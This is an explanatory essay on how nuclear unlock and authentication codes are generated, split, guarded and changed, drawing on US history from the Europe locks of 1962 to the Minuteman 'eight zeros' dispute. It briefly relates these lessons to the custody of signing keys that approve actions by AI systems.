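# Custody of nuclear unlock and authentication codes, and its lessons for the keys that approve AI actions

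## What nuclear codes do and why their custody is hard

Nuclear codes are secret values that must be supplied correctly before anyone can use a nuclear weapon. Custody is the work of creating the codes, storing them, replacing them from time to time and, if a state's leader orders an attack, getting them to the crews within minutes. Some proposals would let an artificial intelligence (AI) system take certain actions only after a person has approved them with a secret key, and these keys would need custody too.

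The phrase "the nuclear codes" covers two kinds of secret: unlock codes and authentication codes. An unlock code is entered into a device, which stays locked if the code is wrong, even if the order is genuine. For example, a permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until it receives the right code. Launch systems on missiles, submarines and bombers also need unlock codes. A crew uses an authentication code to check an order, by comparing a value in the order with one the crew already has. If the two match, the crew accepts that the order comes from someone entitled to give it, but the match doesn't unlock any device.

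A thief can use a stolen unlock code only if they can also reach a weapon or a launch console. A thief who can get a message to the crews could use a stolen authentication code to send a false order, which the crews would carry out in good faith. An unlock code can stay far from the weapon until the moment of use, but crews need their own copy of an authentication code beforehand so that they can compare it with the one in the message.

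### One order, from the president to a missile

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), by former missile launch officer Bruce Blair, describes minute by minute how an American nuclear launch would proceed if Russian missiles were already in the air. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes the same process, drawing on interviews with retired officials and published accounts.

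An officer follows the president everywhere with a briefcase, the "football", that holds communications equipment and a menu of strike plans. About 17 minutes after the Russian launch, in Blair's timeline, the president tells the command center at the Pentagon which plan to carry out. The officers there challenge the president to prove who is speaking, and the president answers with an authentication code from a card. The code only confirms the president's identity. Knight-Boyle calls it a common misconception that the president holds codes that launch weapons.

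The command center then writes an Emergency Action Message, a coded order of roughly 150 characters. It contains the chosen plan, the launch time, authentication codes for the crews and the codes that unlock the missiles. Blair allows two minutes for writing and sending it; Knight-Boyle thinks one is enough. In an underground capsule, two missile officers open a safe, take out a sealed authenticator, which is an authentication code delivered to them earlier, and compare it with the message. If it matches, they enter the plan number, unlock the missiles with the codes in the message, and turn their keys at the set time. Five crews share a squadron of 50 missiles. Each crew's key turn counts as one vote, and two votes are enough to launch. Blair estimates that the missiles start leaving their silos about five minutes after the president speaks.

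A crew can learn from a matching code that an order came through the proper channel, but not whether the order is lawful or sane. Knight-Boyle points out that officers in a capsule have almost no other information to judge by. Any questioning has to happen earlier, at the command center. Better custody would not remove this limit, which applies to any code.

### Who makes the codes

The Week's *Generating the nuclear codes and more* reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American government's codemaking and eavesdropping service, generates and distributes every unlock and launch code, and that a largely underground plant in Maryland makes and packages the physical keys. The NSA itself confirms only that its tasks include cryptographic products for nuclear command and control. Knight-Boyle reports that an NSA machine also produces the president's code, which changes daily.

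US Strategic Command, the military headquarters in charge of nuclear forces, passes codes to the missile bases. In Energy Daily's *Updating The Code For Doomsday* (2004), a code controller at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota said the codes arrived in a vault on the base over a fiber-optic link. Controllers copied the six types of code onto various media for crews and maintenance teams to carry into the field. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuke Field Vigilance* explains that each missile needs two sets of codes, one at the launch control center and one at the missile.

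Published accounts disagree a little about who generates the codes. A controller at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana told Park, in *The Code to Nuclear Security*, that the base unit generates launch codes, communication codes and "inhibit" codes, which let one crew block another crew's mistaken launch. Noffsinger (2024), in *20AF completes first NAF-wide Remote Code Change*, says the launch, enable and encryption materials come from the NSA. Both are probably right, with the NSA supplying the secret material and the base turning it into values for particular sites, but no public source settles the question.

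Either way, people other than the president and the crews handle working codes every year. Until recently, the yearly replacement also meant opening 450 missile sites so maintenance teams could install the new codes by hand. In 2024, crews sent the codes from the launch control centers instead, which by Noffsinger's figures cut the time sites stand open by 1,800 hours a year.

### Split knowledge and two-person control

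Two safeguards recur in every case of code custody, and people often confuse them. NIST, the American standards agency, defines both. In *split knowledge*, separate people or teams each hold one part of a secret, so none of them knows the whole. In *two-person control*, at least two authorized people watch over the material at all times, and each can recognize a wrong procedure.

Custodians of anything important generally want both two-person control and split knowledge, because neither guarantees the other. If two officers, Ann and Ben, both know a safe's six-digit combination and a rule forbids either to be in the room alone, they have two-person control as long as they keep the rule. But they don't have split knowledge, so Ann can open the safe if she slips in at night. If instead Ann knows only the first three digits and Ben only the last three, they have split knowledge, and Ann can't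 open the safe by herself. But if Ben dials his half after Ann dials hers and then leaves, two-person control has failed, because Ann is alone with an open safe.

Splitting a number by cutting its digits in half is also weak. Knowing her half reduces the combinations Ann has to try from a million to a thousand. NIST's stricter wording excludes this. If a key is divided into n shares and k are needed to recover it, someone with k – 1 shares must learn nothing about the key, except possibly its length.

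The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) details the rules about people that two-person control depends on. Commanders mark out "no-lone zones". Both members of a team must be certified by a program that screens people for reliability, be trained, and know the task well enough to spot a wrong act promptly. Two people with only interim certificates cannot form a team. A guard at the entrance cannot count as the second person for someone inside. A violation occurs whenever a lone person has the opportunity to tamper with something, even if nothing happens. A moment out of sight is not a violation if the person had no chance to do harm. An emergency can justify an exception, but a war exercise does not count as an emergency.

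Another rule, in the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), bars anyone cleared for "Sigma 14" information from serving on a two-person team with access to a weapon. Sigma 14 information includes ways of getting around a weapon's protections, so the rule separates that knowledge from access to the weapon.

Having enough people in the room doesn't guarantee any of this. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that three missile officers at Minot, one more than the rule requires, all fell asleep in a crew rest area while they had classified launch code devices with them.

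### Always and never

People who work with nuclear weapons talk about the "always/never rule". According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* chapter, this means a weapon must work every time the president orders its use and must not go off at any other time. Missile officers use "positive control" to mean being able to launch whenever the president orders it, and "nuclear surety" to mean being able to prevent every other launch, according to Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*. NIST's definition of the secret material itself has the same two parts, requiring it to "assure release" at the president's direction and to secure the weapon against unauthorized use.

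Engineers can quantify the risk of a nuclear accident. The Department of Defense requires that the chance of a premature detonation in normal conditions be at most one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. That requirement includes no such figure for deliberate misuse, and it is hard to see how anyone would calculate one. The department's 2024 instruction defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an event, with no absolute assurance.

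Nearly every decision about custody helps meet one of the two demands but makes the other harder to meet. This trade-off is mildest for code length. Someone who tries one code every ten seconds can try all four-digit codes in less than 28 hours, but would need about 32 years to try all eight-digit ones. Longer codes also give the crew more chances to make a mistake. If a crew under stress gets one digit in 200 wrong, it enters a four-digit code correctly 98% of the time and an eight-digit code 96% of the time, and it can usually try again. A longer code therefore hinders the crew very little, unless the lock shuts permanently after a few wrong attempts.

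Extra copies of the codes add risk. According to Blair, if an attack disables the Pentagon's command center, its replacement could be an alternate center near Camp David, a command aircraft or Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska. Each needs valid codes to take over, so each is another place that could leak codes or send a false order by mistake. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

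Adding holders makes misuse harder and delay more likely. Suppose that any given holder is available 95% of the time, that there is a 1% chance that a given holder would join in misuse, and that the holders are independent of each other:

| Who must act | Chance that a real order goes through | Chance that enough holders would misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 95% | 1% |
| Both of two holders | 90% | 0.01% |
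| Any two of five holders | 99.997% | 0.1% |

The bottom row has the same structure as the Minuteman vote. Designers like this structure because it does better than a single holder on both counts. Wiese makes the military version of this argument, that one crew can neither launch alone nor stop the others from carrying out a lawful launch.

Two-person control assumes that the two holders won't be compromised together, and that assumption is its weak point. At the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport in 1983, two guards each knew part of the vault combination. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017) recounts that an employee working with the robbers told them which two guards to target. The robbers doused both with a flammable liquid, and both gave in, so the second holder added almost no protection. Requiring two approvals can also be risky when an immediate response is necessary, and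 NIST's catalogue of security controls, reproduced in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, directs organizations to weigh that risk.

The most consequential choice is when to deliver the unlock code. If it comes only with the launch order, a crew in peacetime doesn't have the code needed to fire a missile, so no one can get it by robbing or threatening them. But the weapon then depends on a message getting through during a nuclear attack. In a paper on launch authority, the Congressional Research Service says a missile from Russia would arrive in around 30 minutes, and cites analysts who give the president less than ten of those minutes to decide. The United States has mostly chosen late delivery and spent heavily to make the message arrive. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of $154 billion over ten years for the network of warning, command and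 communications, including aircraft that can take over from command centers on the ground. The crews of those aircraft must be able to issue valid orders, so late delivery brings back the problem of extra copies of the codes.

### Digital signatures and approval keys

A digital signature is a number that someone computes from a message and a secret signing key. The signer reduces the message to a short digest and combines the digest with the key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the result, as TechTarget's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* explains. A valid signature shows who signed and that nobody has altered the message since, which are the main purposes named in NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*. A thief who reads the secret on a crew's sealed authenticator card may be able to forge an order, but a public key does not help a forger. An approval key is a signing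 key whose signature an AI system, a chip or a connected device must verify before it carries out an action. The verifier holds no secret, so the custody problem lies entirely on the signing side, where the key must again be both available to its holders and secret from everyone else. If the holders lose the key or cannot reach it in time, they cannot approve actions the system's owners want, some of which might be urgent. Anyone who copies the key can approve any action, and the signatures will pass every check.

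### What the public can know

Much of the record on nuclear codes is secret. The Department of Defense's 2024 instruction marks five documents in its reference list as classified, including the directive on command and control and the instruction on controlling the use of nuclear weapons. An instruction on protecting coding equipment has the same "S" prefix as the classified ones. A separate secrecy category, Sigma 15, covers the design of use control, meaning the locks and procedures that prevent unauthorized use.

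The remaining sources are uneven. Unclassified handbooks and instructions are reliable on definitions and responsibilities but leave out how the codes work. Air Force news stories describe real jobs and steps, but public affairs staff wrote them to reassure. Former officers such as Blair give the most detail, though some of it is from memory and some is old. Even the 150-character length given above for a launch order rests on a news graphic that Knight-Boyle cites and on Blair's remark that the order is half as long as a tweet. Declassified papers are the best evidence of why officials made their choices, but they offer much more on the early Cold War than on anything recent.

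## Unlock codes for American weapons in Europe

The first nuclear weapons to get coded locks were American ones stationed in Europe. By the early 1960s the United States had placed thousands of warheads with the forces of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), its alliance with Canada, Turkey and much of Western Europe. Some were for American units, but many were for allied units to deliver with their own aircraft and missiles. Americans kept custody of those warheads until an order came.

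*Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter in a security textbook, opens with an inspection of air bases in Germany and Turkey that found weak American custody of nuclear weapons. An allied aircraft stood on the runway with working nuclear weapons aboard and a foreign pilot in the cockpit, ready to leave at the first warning. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The visitors asked the sentry at the German base what he would do if the pilot suddenly took off. He said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist from Los Alamos, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

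### A safety switch becomes a lock

Agnew already knew of a device that might work better than a sentry. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) traces it to a safety problem. Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, were fitting warheads with sensors that prevented arming until they detected the forces of a real flight. Such sensors couldn't work for demolition charges, which soldiers carry to the target and leave on a timer. So a Sandia engineer, Don Wilkes, invented a switch that closed only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. Stevens calls the series "a code, but not in a cryptographic sense", because it was meant to be a signal that no accident would produce.

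Sandia staff showed Agnew the switch at a routine briefing in 1960. That December he traveled to NATO bases as scientific adviser to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional committee that oversaw nuclear weapons. He came back convinced that the switch could keep a weapon locked until someone with authority sent the signal.

He described the design in a January 1961 memo. A small decoder inside the weapon, which nobody could reach without taking the weapon apart, would interrupt the arming circuits. A cable would connect the decoder to a socket on the outside. The circuits would close only when the right signal came through the socket, and that signal could be changed later.

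The armed services opposed the device. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and they put readiness first. Three committees studied the question in 1961 and early 1962, and according to Stevens, some of the studies recommended no hardware on the grounds that ordinary security was enough. The services also insisted on renaming the device, which Sandia had called a "prescribed action link". It became a "permissive action link".

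Civilian officials were less comfortable. OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (2020) reproduces and summarizes declassified papers, including a comment by an official named Pender, who felt after reading two papers on the subject that units in the field would use their weapons "when and how they see fit" in a conflict. According to the OpEdNews summary, the Joint Committee went further and asked whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of the weapons on allied fighter-bombers.

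President Kennedy stopped sending further warheads to allied forces when he took office in January 1961, but let the shipments resume in the spring of 1962, before any of the locks were ready. *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962) puts the number of warheads in place for allied forces at about 1,580 by that July, up from about 500. Officials told the committee that the locks would come later, beginning with the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey. They also said detailed publicity about American custody of the alert aircraft would be undesirable until the locks had made that custody "more effective".

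### Memorandum 160

On 6 June 1962 Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, which committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, for both allied and American forces. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains the memorandum and a supporting memo by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner.

Wiesner listed four purposes a lock might serve, from the least to the most technically difficult. The first was to stop a single psychotic individual. The second was to meet the legal and political requirements of American control, and the third was to prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops during high tension or combat. The fourth was to prevent a group or foreign power from using a weapon it had seized. He thought existing precautions had partly met the first aim. The fourth would need a weapon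 that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock, and nobody had built one.

He then priced five programs, each covering more weapons than the one before:

| Weapons to be locked | Finished by | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy, and bombs for allied aircraft on alert | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| All weapons for allied forces, except those for British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
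| All weapons for allied forces | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
| The same, plus weapons for American forces in NATO, except those on American systems based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
| The same, plus American weapons in Britain and on carriers in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

Kennedy chose the last and most expensive option. More than half of its cost was for weapons that Americans would fire, so distrust of allies can't have been the whole motive. *Nuclear Command and Control* goes too far the other way by treating the fear of a deranged officer as Wiesner's main concern. Wiesner listed it first because it was the easiest aim to meet. The chapter also presents the memorandum as a response to the Cuban missile crisis, which came four months after Kennedy signed it.

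The planned hardware was crude. Bombs and longer-range missile warheads would get an electromechanical lock with a preset number. Some bombs could not easily take this lock, so they would have a mechanical combination lock over the socket for a plug needed to arm the weapon. The plugs for these bombs, for short-range missiles and for the eight-inch artillery shell would stay in safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner had no solution for the Davy Crockett, because none of the available equipment suited a nuclear weapon so small and possibly so near the front.

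The memo did not settle who would hold the combinations. Wiesner wrote that they could be kept "at any echelon of command", and that the American officer guarding a weapon could have its combination if circumstances required it. The weapon would then be as ready as it had been without a lock, but the code would be a safeguard in name only, since the same person would have both the weapon and the combination. Wiesner mentioned this option twice, probably to reassure commanders who feared that a lost message would leave them with useless weapons. Because of the same fear, the panels for Minuteman missiles were later set to zeros.

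### How custodians unlocked a weapon

Opening the early electromechanical lock took two American custodians and a portable decoder. Each custodian knew two digits of a four-digit code. They plugged the decoder's cable into the weapon and entered the digits by turning knobs on the decoder. Small gears and cams inside the weapon then turned for 30 seconds to two and a half minutes before a switch closed.

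The American custodians were not supposed to act until the order had reached the base by two routes. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual, describes the arrangement in the 1990s. NATO commanders send the mission to the allied unit, and American commanders separately send permission to the custodians. The custodians hand over the weapon only after valid orders have come through both channels, and they remain responsible for it until they also receive an order releasing it for use. The transfer and release orders normally arrive together. An allied government therefore cannot get the weapon by ordering its own pilots to take off, and the custodians cannot use it themselves because they have no aircraft.

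The manual gives no time limit for any of this. The locks added a delay that is easier to estimate. If one team had to unlock four alert aircraft one after another, and each lock took the full two and a half minutes, the last aircraft would be ready ten minutes after the team started. At a storage site with 40 weapons and one decoder, unlocking them all would take 100 minutes. Wiesner did not expect the code to need a separate message, since headquarters could send it wherever they could send an order to fire. Most of the waiting would come before the unlocking, while leaders decided and messages passed down two chains of command.

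A custodian who knew two of the four digits had only a hundred combinations left to try. Trying them all would take a little over four hours if each attempt was slow, or 50 minutes with a fast lock. In practice, two-person control protected the weapon, because a custodian needed that much time alone with both the weapon and the decoder.

Once the switch had closed, the code no longer protected the weapon. Stevens explains that designers accepted this because they want a use-control switch to close soon after the order arrives, so that the crew is ready. They want a safety switch, by contrast, to close as late as possible, after the weapon is irrevocably on its way to the target, so that a crash does not set it off. Between unlocking and firing, control of the weapon again depended on the people around it.

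### Longer codes and a limit on wrong tries

Engineers sorted permissive action links into lettered categories, with longer codes in later categories. Category A, for missile warheads such as the one on the Pershing, took a single four-digit code, which a crew had to enter on the ground. Category B, for bombs, also took four digits, but a pilot could enter them from the cockpit. An aircraft could therefore take off with its bomb locked, and the pilot could receive the code in flight. In a single-seat aircraft, this also meant that one person had the whole code.

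Category D, first designed for the Lance missile, accepted six different six-digit codes. Category F took twelve-digit codes. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, the weapons laboratories found that people could not manage more than twelve digits under battlefield conditions. Accounts disagree about how many digits the older mechanical locks took, with figures ranging from three to five.

Later models of Category B, and the categories after it, also limited wrong tries. After too many, the weapon disabled itself, and in Categories D and F it then had to go back to the factory. This limit protects a code far better than an extra digit does. Suppose that a lock allows ten tries (the real number is not public). However much time a thief has, the chance of guessing the code is one in 1,000 for four digits and one in 100,000 for six. If any of six six-digit codes would open the weapon,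 the thief's chance rises to six in 100,000. The limit also removes most of the weakness in the split code. A custodian who knows half of a four-digit code would be certain to find the rest with unlimited tries, but with ten tries has one chance in ten and will probably disable the weapon.

The drawback is that anyone who can reach the keypad can now disable the weapon by entering wrong codes. This could help custodians who are about to be overrun, but it also gives saboteurs an easy way to disable a weapon that a commander needs.

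The first switch was noisy, and its designers worried that someone might work out the code by listening. Stevens recounts that the NSA spent about two weeks trying to pick a prototype and failed. John Kane, an engineer in the same Sandia division as the inventor, was not satisfied and found a way to pick it after some experiments of his own. Sandia later made such attacks a regular part of development, under the name "blackhatting". Stevens's definition of blackhatting covers only attacks on the hardware and excludes code management and other administrative procedures, so a lock could pass every test even if its code was stored insecurely.

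### One code for all weapons, or one for each

Wiesner noticed that his locks created a second problem, which he called one of "communication and management". Its complexity would depend on who held the numbers that opened the locks and on whether those numbers differed between weapons.

Giving every weapon the same code makes release easy, because headquarters has to send only one number. But *Nuclear Command and Control* notes that technicians who exposed an early lock during maintenance, for example to replace the power supply, might learn its code. If all weapons shared that code, a technician at one depot could unlock any weapon in Europe, and the only remedy would be to recode them all.

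Giving each weapon its own code limits the damage from a leak to one weapon. But then headquarters has to get thousands of codes to the right places during a war. The chapter puts the number of weapons with NATO commands at about 7,000. With that many weapons, six-digit codes and messages of 150 characters, roughly the length of a launch order today, the choices look like this:

| Arrangement | Digits needed to release every weapon | Messages | Weapons exposed by one leaked code |
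|---|---|---|---|
| One code for all | 6 | 1 | 7,000 |
| One code for each group of 50 | 840 | 6 | 50 |
| One code for each weapon | 42,000 | 280 | 1 |

The middle row describes a group code, which a small batch of weapons shares. Group codes also let a president release some weapons and keep the rest locked. That became important later in the 1960s, when American plans moved from using everything at once to measured responses. The chapter's example is an order releasing all the nuclear artillery in Germany and nothing else.

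Category D locks had six codes, which a declassified government summary describes as giving a "selective unlock capability". Nobody has published how commanders assigned the codes, but a shell might, for example, accept one code shared with every weapon in Europe, another shared with all weapons in the same country, a third with all artillery and a fourth with all weapons at its storage site. Sending a single code would then unlock only the weapons the president had chosen. There were also training codes, which got a response from the lock without opening it, and codes that disabled the weapon.

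Groups reduce the harm from a leak but do not remove it. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes a more ambitious aim, a "universal unlock" that only the president or a legal successor could give, from which equipment could calculate each weapon's code. The calculation would have to be irreversible, because otherwise a technician who disarmed one bomb to change its battery could work backward from its code to the number that unlocks them all.

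A *one-way function*, a calculation that is easy to carry out but impractical to reverse, does this. A headquarters could hold a long master number and feed it into the function with the name of a group, say "artillery, Germany", to get a group number. Feeding that group number and a weapon's serial number into the function again would give the code for that weapon. To release the German artillery, headquarters would send only the group number, and equipment at each site would compute the codes it needs. Only someone with the master number could unlock every weapon. A technician who learned the code for weapon 212 couldn't find the code for weapon 213, and a unit that received the German group number couldn't find the Italian one.

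The master has to be long for this to work. If it had only six digits, the technician could use an ordinary computer to run all million possible masters through the function and keep those that produced the code for weapon 212. A second leaked code would almost certainly identify the right one. The individual codes can stay short enough for a soldier to enter if the lock limits wrong tries.

How much of this the United States built is uncertain. The record shows that each lock had multiple codes and that one transmission could open a chosen set of weapons. The need for one-way derivation follows from the maintenance problem, but no declassified document shows the scheme in use, and the version above is only an illustration. *Nuclear Command and Control* says that American systems "now use public-key cryptography" for the purpose, but cites no document for it. Sandia course material from 1998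 mentions a prototype lock based on public-key cryptography that had not been deployed. The chapter dates from around 2020, so the two statements could both be true if the change came after 1998. The first locks certainly didn't use such cryptography, because a train of gears with a four-digit setting can't carry out the calculation.

### Where the codes were kept

Two Sandia engineers, Don Cotter and Leon Smith, went to Europe to help officers devise a system for managing the codes and releasing them on the president's authority. The planners had to decide how far down the chain of command to keep copies. They gave high priority to surviving a Soviet attack, so they distributed the codes fairly widely, including to alternate command posts, but not to the people in charge of individual weapons.

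At least some air bases kept codes on hand, apparently in encrypted form. Air Force instructions put them among the first things to destroy in an emergency. Encrypted storage is a sensible compromise. In wartime the base needs to receive only the decryption key rather than thousands of digits, and a thief who breaks into the safe in peacetime gets nothing usable. But if the base destroys its codes too early, it has to wait for them to be sent again.

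The batteries and chargers that powered the decoders also became unreliable, and Sandia sent two more engineers to Europe to deal with them. Stevens describes "extreme resentment" among some military people, who felt that civilians had forced the locks on them and made their missions less likely to succeed. He knew of former officers who were still resentful in retirement. This matters for custody because the people who resented the locks were also looking after the codes.

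### The slow arrival of the locks

Wiesner scheduled the whole program to finish by August 1964. Some locks were in place by the missile crisis of October 1962, but the Jupiters in Turkey, which were supposed to get them first, still had none. On Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs told the American commander there to destroy the missiles if anyone tried to launch them without the president's permission, much as Agnew had advised the sentry.

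The government gave the project the highest national priority in March 1963, according to the President and the Bomb's *Document Library*, an online collection. But in July 1964, a month before the planned finish, the Department of Defense's *Letter to McGeorge Bundy from the Deputy Secretary of Defense* (1964) enclosed a modified schedule with requirements running into 1966.

A decade later, many of the shorter-range nuclear weapons in Europe still had no permissive action links. The American defense secretary learned this in 1974, when fighting broke out between two NATO members, almost certainly Greece and Turkey, which clashed over Cyprus that summer. He also learned that some of the two countries' commanders wanted to get hold of the weapons. This was close to the hardest case on Wiesner's list, in which an ally with its own quarrel takes the weapons by force.

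The installation took another two years to finish. It must have included the combination locks that Wiesner had proposed as a stopgap, because about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks in 1981. Those locks could not be opened remotely and did not offer a choice of several codes.

Better designs had been available for years. The Livermore laboratory began work in 1961 on a system that would ruin the weapon if someone tried to bypass the lock, and by 1964 the approach had proved workable. Sandia, which had taken over the program, completed its development projects by mid-1965. But no weapon project adopted the result, so Sandia shelved the technology "to await a customer" and disbanded the team, according to Stevens.

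### Recoding without seeing the code

Every code that people handle becomes less secret as staff change jobs and weapons go through maintenance. Recoding restores the secrecy, but the new code is itself exposed if someone has to carry it to the weapon and enter it. By the 1990s, recoding also depended on equipment from three or four different decades, which varied by weapon, and much of it was hard to maintain.

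Sandia began working on a replacement, the Code Management System, in 1995. It went into service for the weapons in Europe on 30 November 2001. Sandia Lab News' *Modernized system to manage codes for nation's nuclear weapons complete* describes nine software and five hardware products, with about 160,000 lines of code. The field equipment fits in a kit the size of a small suitcase, and Sandia and its partner plant had delivered parts for 50 kits. The central piece is a processor that looks like a large metal laptop and contains three cryptographic chips. Custodians can use the kit to lock, unlock and recode weapons, and to check and track the codes.

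The important change is that the system, together with a modification to the B61, the American bomb kept in Europe, encrypts recoding from end to end, so that the codes "are never exposed" while custodians change them. The article does not give the steps, but the phrase implies roughly that equipment at a headquarters generates a new code and encrypts it for a particular weapon. The suitcase would then carry the encrypted code to the base and pass it through the cable to the weapon, and only the electronics inside the weapon could decrypt it. The custodians could confirm that the recoding worked without knowing the code, so they would have nothing to write down, sell or reveal under threat.

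Sandia called designs of this type "no-knowledge systems." They are stricter than split knowledge because two custodians who conspire still cannot piece together the code. The method requires weapons that can do their own decryption. The older electromechanical locks could not, so the bombs had to change along with the suitcase. The method also moves the custody problem, because someone must put the decryption key into each weapon and protect the headquarters equipment that holds its counterpart. A person who corrupted that equipment might compromise many weapons at once. Sandia made its claim only about recoding, and the article does not cover what custodians see when they unlock a weapon on a real order.

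Sandia planned to replace the remaining equipment by early 2004 for all American military users and for the civilian agency that builds the weapons. The Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the budget request for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, includes a plan to "develop then deploy the next generation Code Management System".

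## Minuteman missiles and the code of eight zeros

While engineers were fitting locks to the weapons in Europe, the Air Force was filling missile silos at home. The first Minuteman missiles, which could reach Russia from the northern United States, went on alert during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the force later grew to 1,000. The missiles belonged to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers and missiles. Each crew looked after ten missiles and could take control of the other 40 in its squadron.

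*Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004) recounts Blair's January 2004 conversation with Robert McNamara, the defense secretary for most of the 1960s, about the coded locks on these missiles. McNamara said he had personally seen to their installation and regarded them as essential. Blair told him the locks were there but everyone knew the combination, which was eight zeros. McNamara said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged" and wanted to know who had authorized it.

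### Blair's claim

Blair knew the equipment from his Air Force service, which ran from 1972 to 1974 and included a period as a launch officer in Montana, according to the National Park Service's *Bruce Blair*. Each launch center had a panel with eight thumbwheels, small numbered wheels like those on a suitcase lock. Officers had to send a missile an "enable" command before it would respond to a launch command. An Air Force officer quoted by Wiese compares enabling to cocking a pistol.

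According to Blair, the wheels had to read 00000000, and the crew used the launch checklist to make sure nobody had dialed in any other digit by mistake. He said SAC had chosen the zeros because it worried less about an unauthorized launch than about a lock that might interfere with a wartime order.

The story got little attention until late 2013, when it spread across the internet in garbled form. *For 20 Years the Nuclear Launch Code at US Minuteman Silos* (2013) called the zeros a launch code and said SAC chose them almost as soon as McNamara left office. Blair described a 15-year period, from 1962 to 1977, and did not say that the zeros had replaced a better code. The zeros alone couldn't launch a missile, since the officers still had to turn their keys.

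Commonplace Facts' *The Nuclear Launch Code* (2020) also wrongly claims that SAC was evading President Kennedy's order of June 1962. That order covered weapons assigned to NATO commands, not the Minuteman missiles. SAC seems to have broken no presidential order, but it left a defense secretary believing in a safeguard that did not exist.

### The Air Force's denial

The House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether the reports were true. The magazine Foreign Policy saw the reply and described it in January 2014, and Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) summarizes that account. In the reply, the Pentagon named Blair and denied that eight zeros had ever been the code for enabling a Minuteman missile. In the copy that Blair (2015) quotes, the denial covers launching as well as enabling.

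The reply also described the safeguards. As Commonplace Facts summarizes them, a missile must first be enabled, and two separate launch centers must then command it to launch, using codes stored in neither center. This fairly describes the system after 1977, but the committee had asked about the years before. Blair says the document pictured the panel installed in 1977 and described its procedure as the one in use during the 1970s, without mentioning that the equipment had changed.

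### What the manuals show

Blair answered the denial with passages from the Air Force's own technical manuals. They can be compared directly:

| | Manual in force in June 1973 | Manual of March 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel setting "under normal conditions" | 00000000 | P7P7P7P7P7P7 |
| What an officer does to enable the missiles | Turns a switch to ENABLE | Dials in an unlock code, then turns the switch |
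| Mention of an unlock code in the launch checklist | None | Step 16A |

The 1973 checklist has no step at which the crew dials anything in. The officers left the wheels as they were and turned one switch by 45 degrees. The Air Force therefore can't be defended by reading "under normal conditions" to mean that the zeros of 1973 were only a resting position. The 1978 setting plainly was one, which the crew would replace with a real code in wartime.

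The manuals give less support on a smaller point, Blair's memory of a checklist step for confirming the zeros. He does not quote such a step in his 2015 reply, and the closest he comes is the rule about the normal setting. Otherwise he relies on his memory and on the thousands of former officers who, he says, could confirm it.

The strongest evidence comes from SAC's own history of 1977, which its historians finished in August 1978, 35 years before the argument in Congress. According to a passage Blair quotes from the declassified text, SAC was about to let one officer sleep while the other kept watch. To make this safe, it needed to end the launch center's "independent launch capability" by "removing the launch enable code" from the center. It would then install a panel that could enable the missiles only with a code sent in the Emergency Action Message.

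SAC could not have removed the code in 1977 unless it was already there. The historians were explaining a program that SAC was proud of and had no reason to invent a weakness in the old equipment. Strategic Air Command's *SAC Missile Chronology 1939–1988* (1990), which does not depend on Blair, also records that the new circuits removed the "remote possibility" of an unauthorized launch by one crew member.

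### How the denial could be literally true

A phrase in the 1973 manual might support the Air Force's statement. When the officer turned the switch, a "secure code for enable command" became available to the next panel, which sent it to the missiles. This suggests that the equipment held its own code. The zeros on the wheels might then have been a setting that let the stored code through unchanged, and the missiles might have received a number other than eight zeros. If so, no code of eight zeros ever enabled a missile, and Blair was wrong to say that the crews knew the code. The passages he quotes don't explain how the wheels and the stored code worked together, so either side could be right about the digits.

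On either reading, the code was nominal, meaning that it existed formally but protected nothing. Everyone in the launch center knew the code if it was eight zeros, and nobody needed to know it if it was a stored number, because turning a switch would send it.

The difference might matter for one threat, a saboteur who dug up the cable between a launch center and a silo and tried to send false commands down it. A code of eight zeros would have helped the saboteur, while a secret stored number would have been a hindrance. Neither would have stopped the officers themselves or a group that captured the launch center. After leaving the Air Force in 1974, Blair began pressing it about terrorists taking over a launch center, and in 1977 he and Garry Brewer published an article on the danger.

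### What stood in the way before 1977

The crews did have other safeguards. The National Park Service's *Missileers* describes a metal box holding the launch keys, with a padlock for each officer. The two key switches were too far apart for one person to turn both. The crew also had authentication codes, but the equipment would still let two officers who ignored the codes enable the missiles and cast a launch vote.

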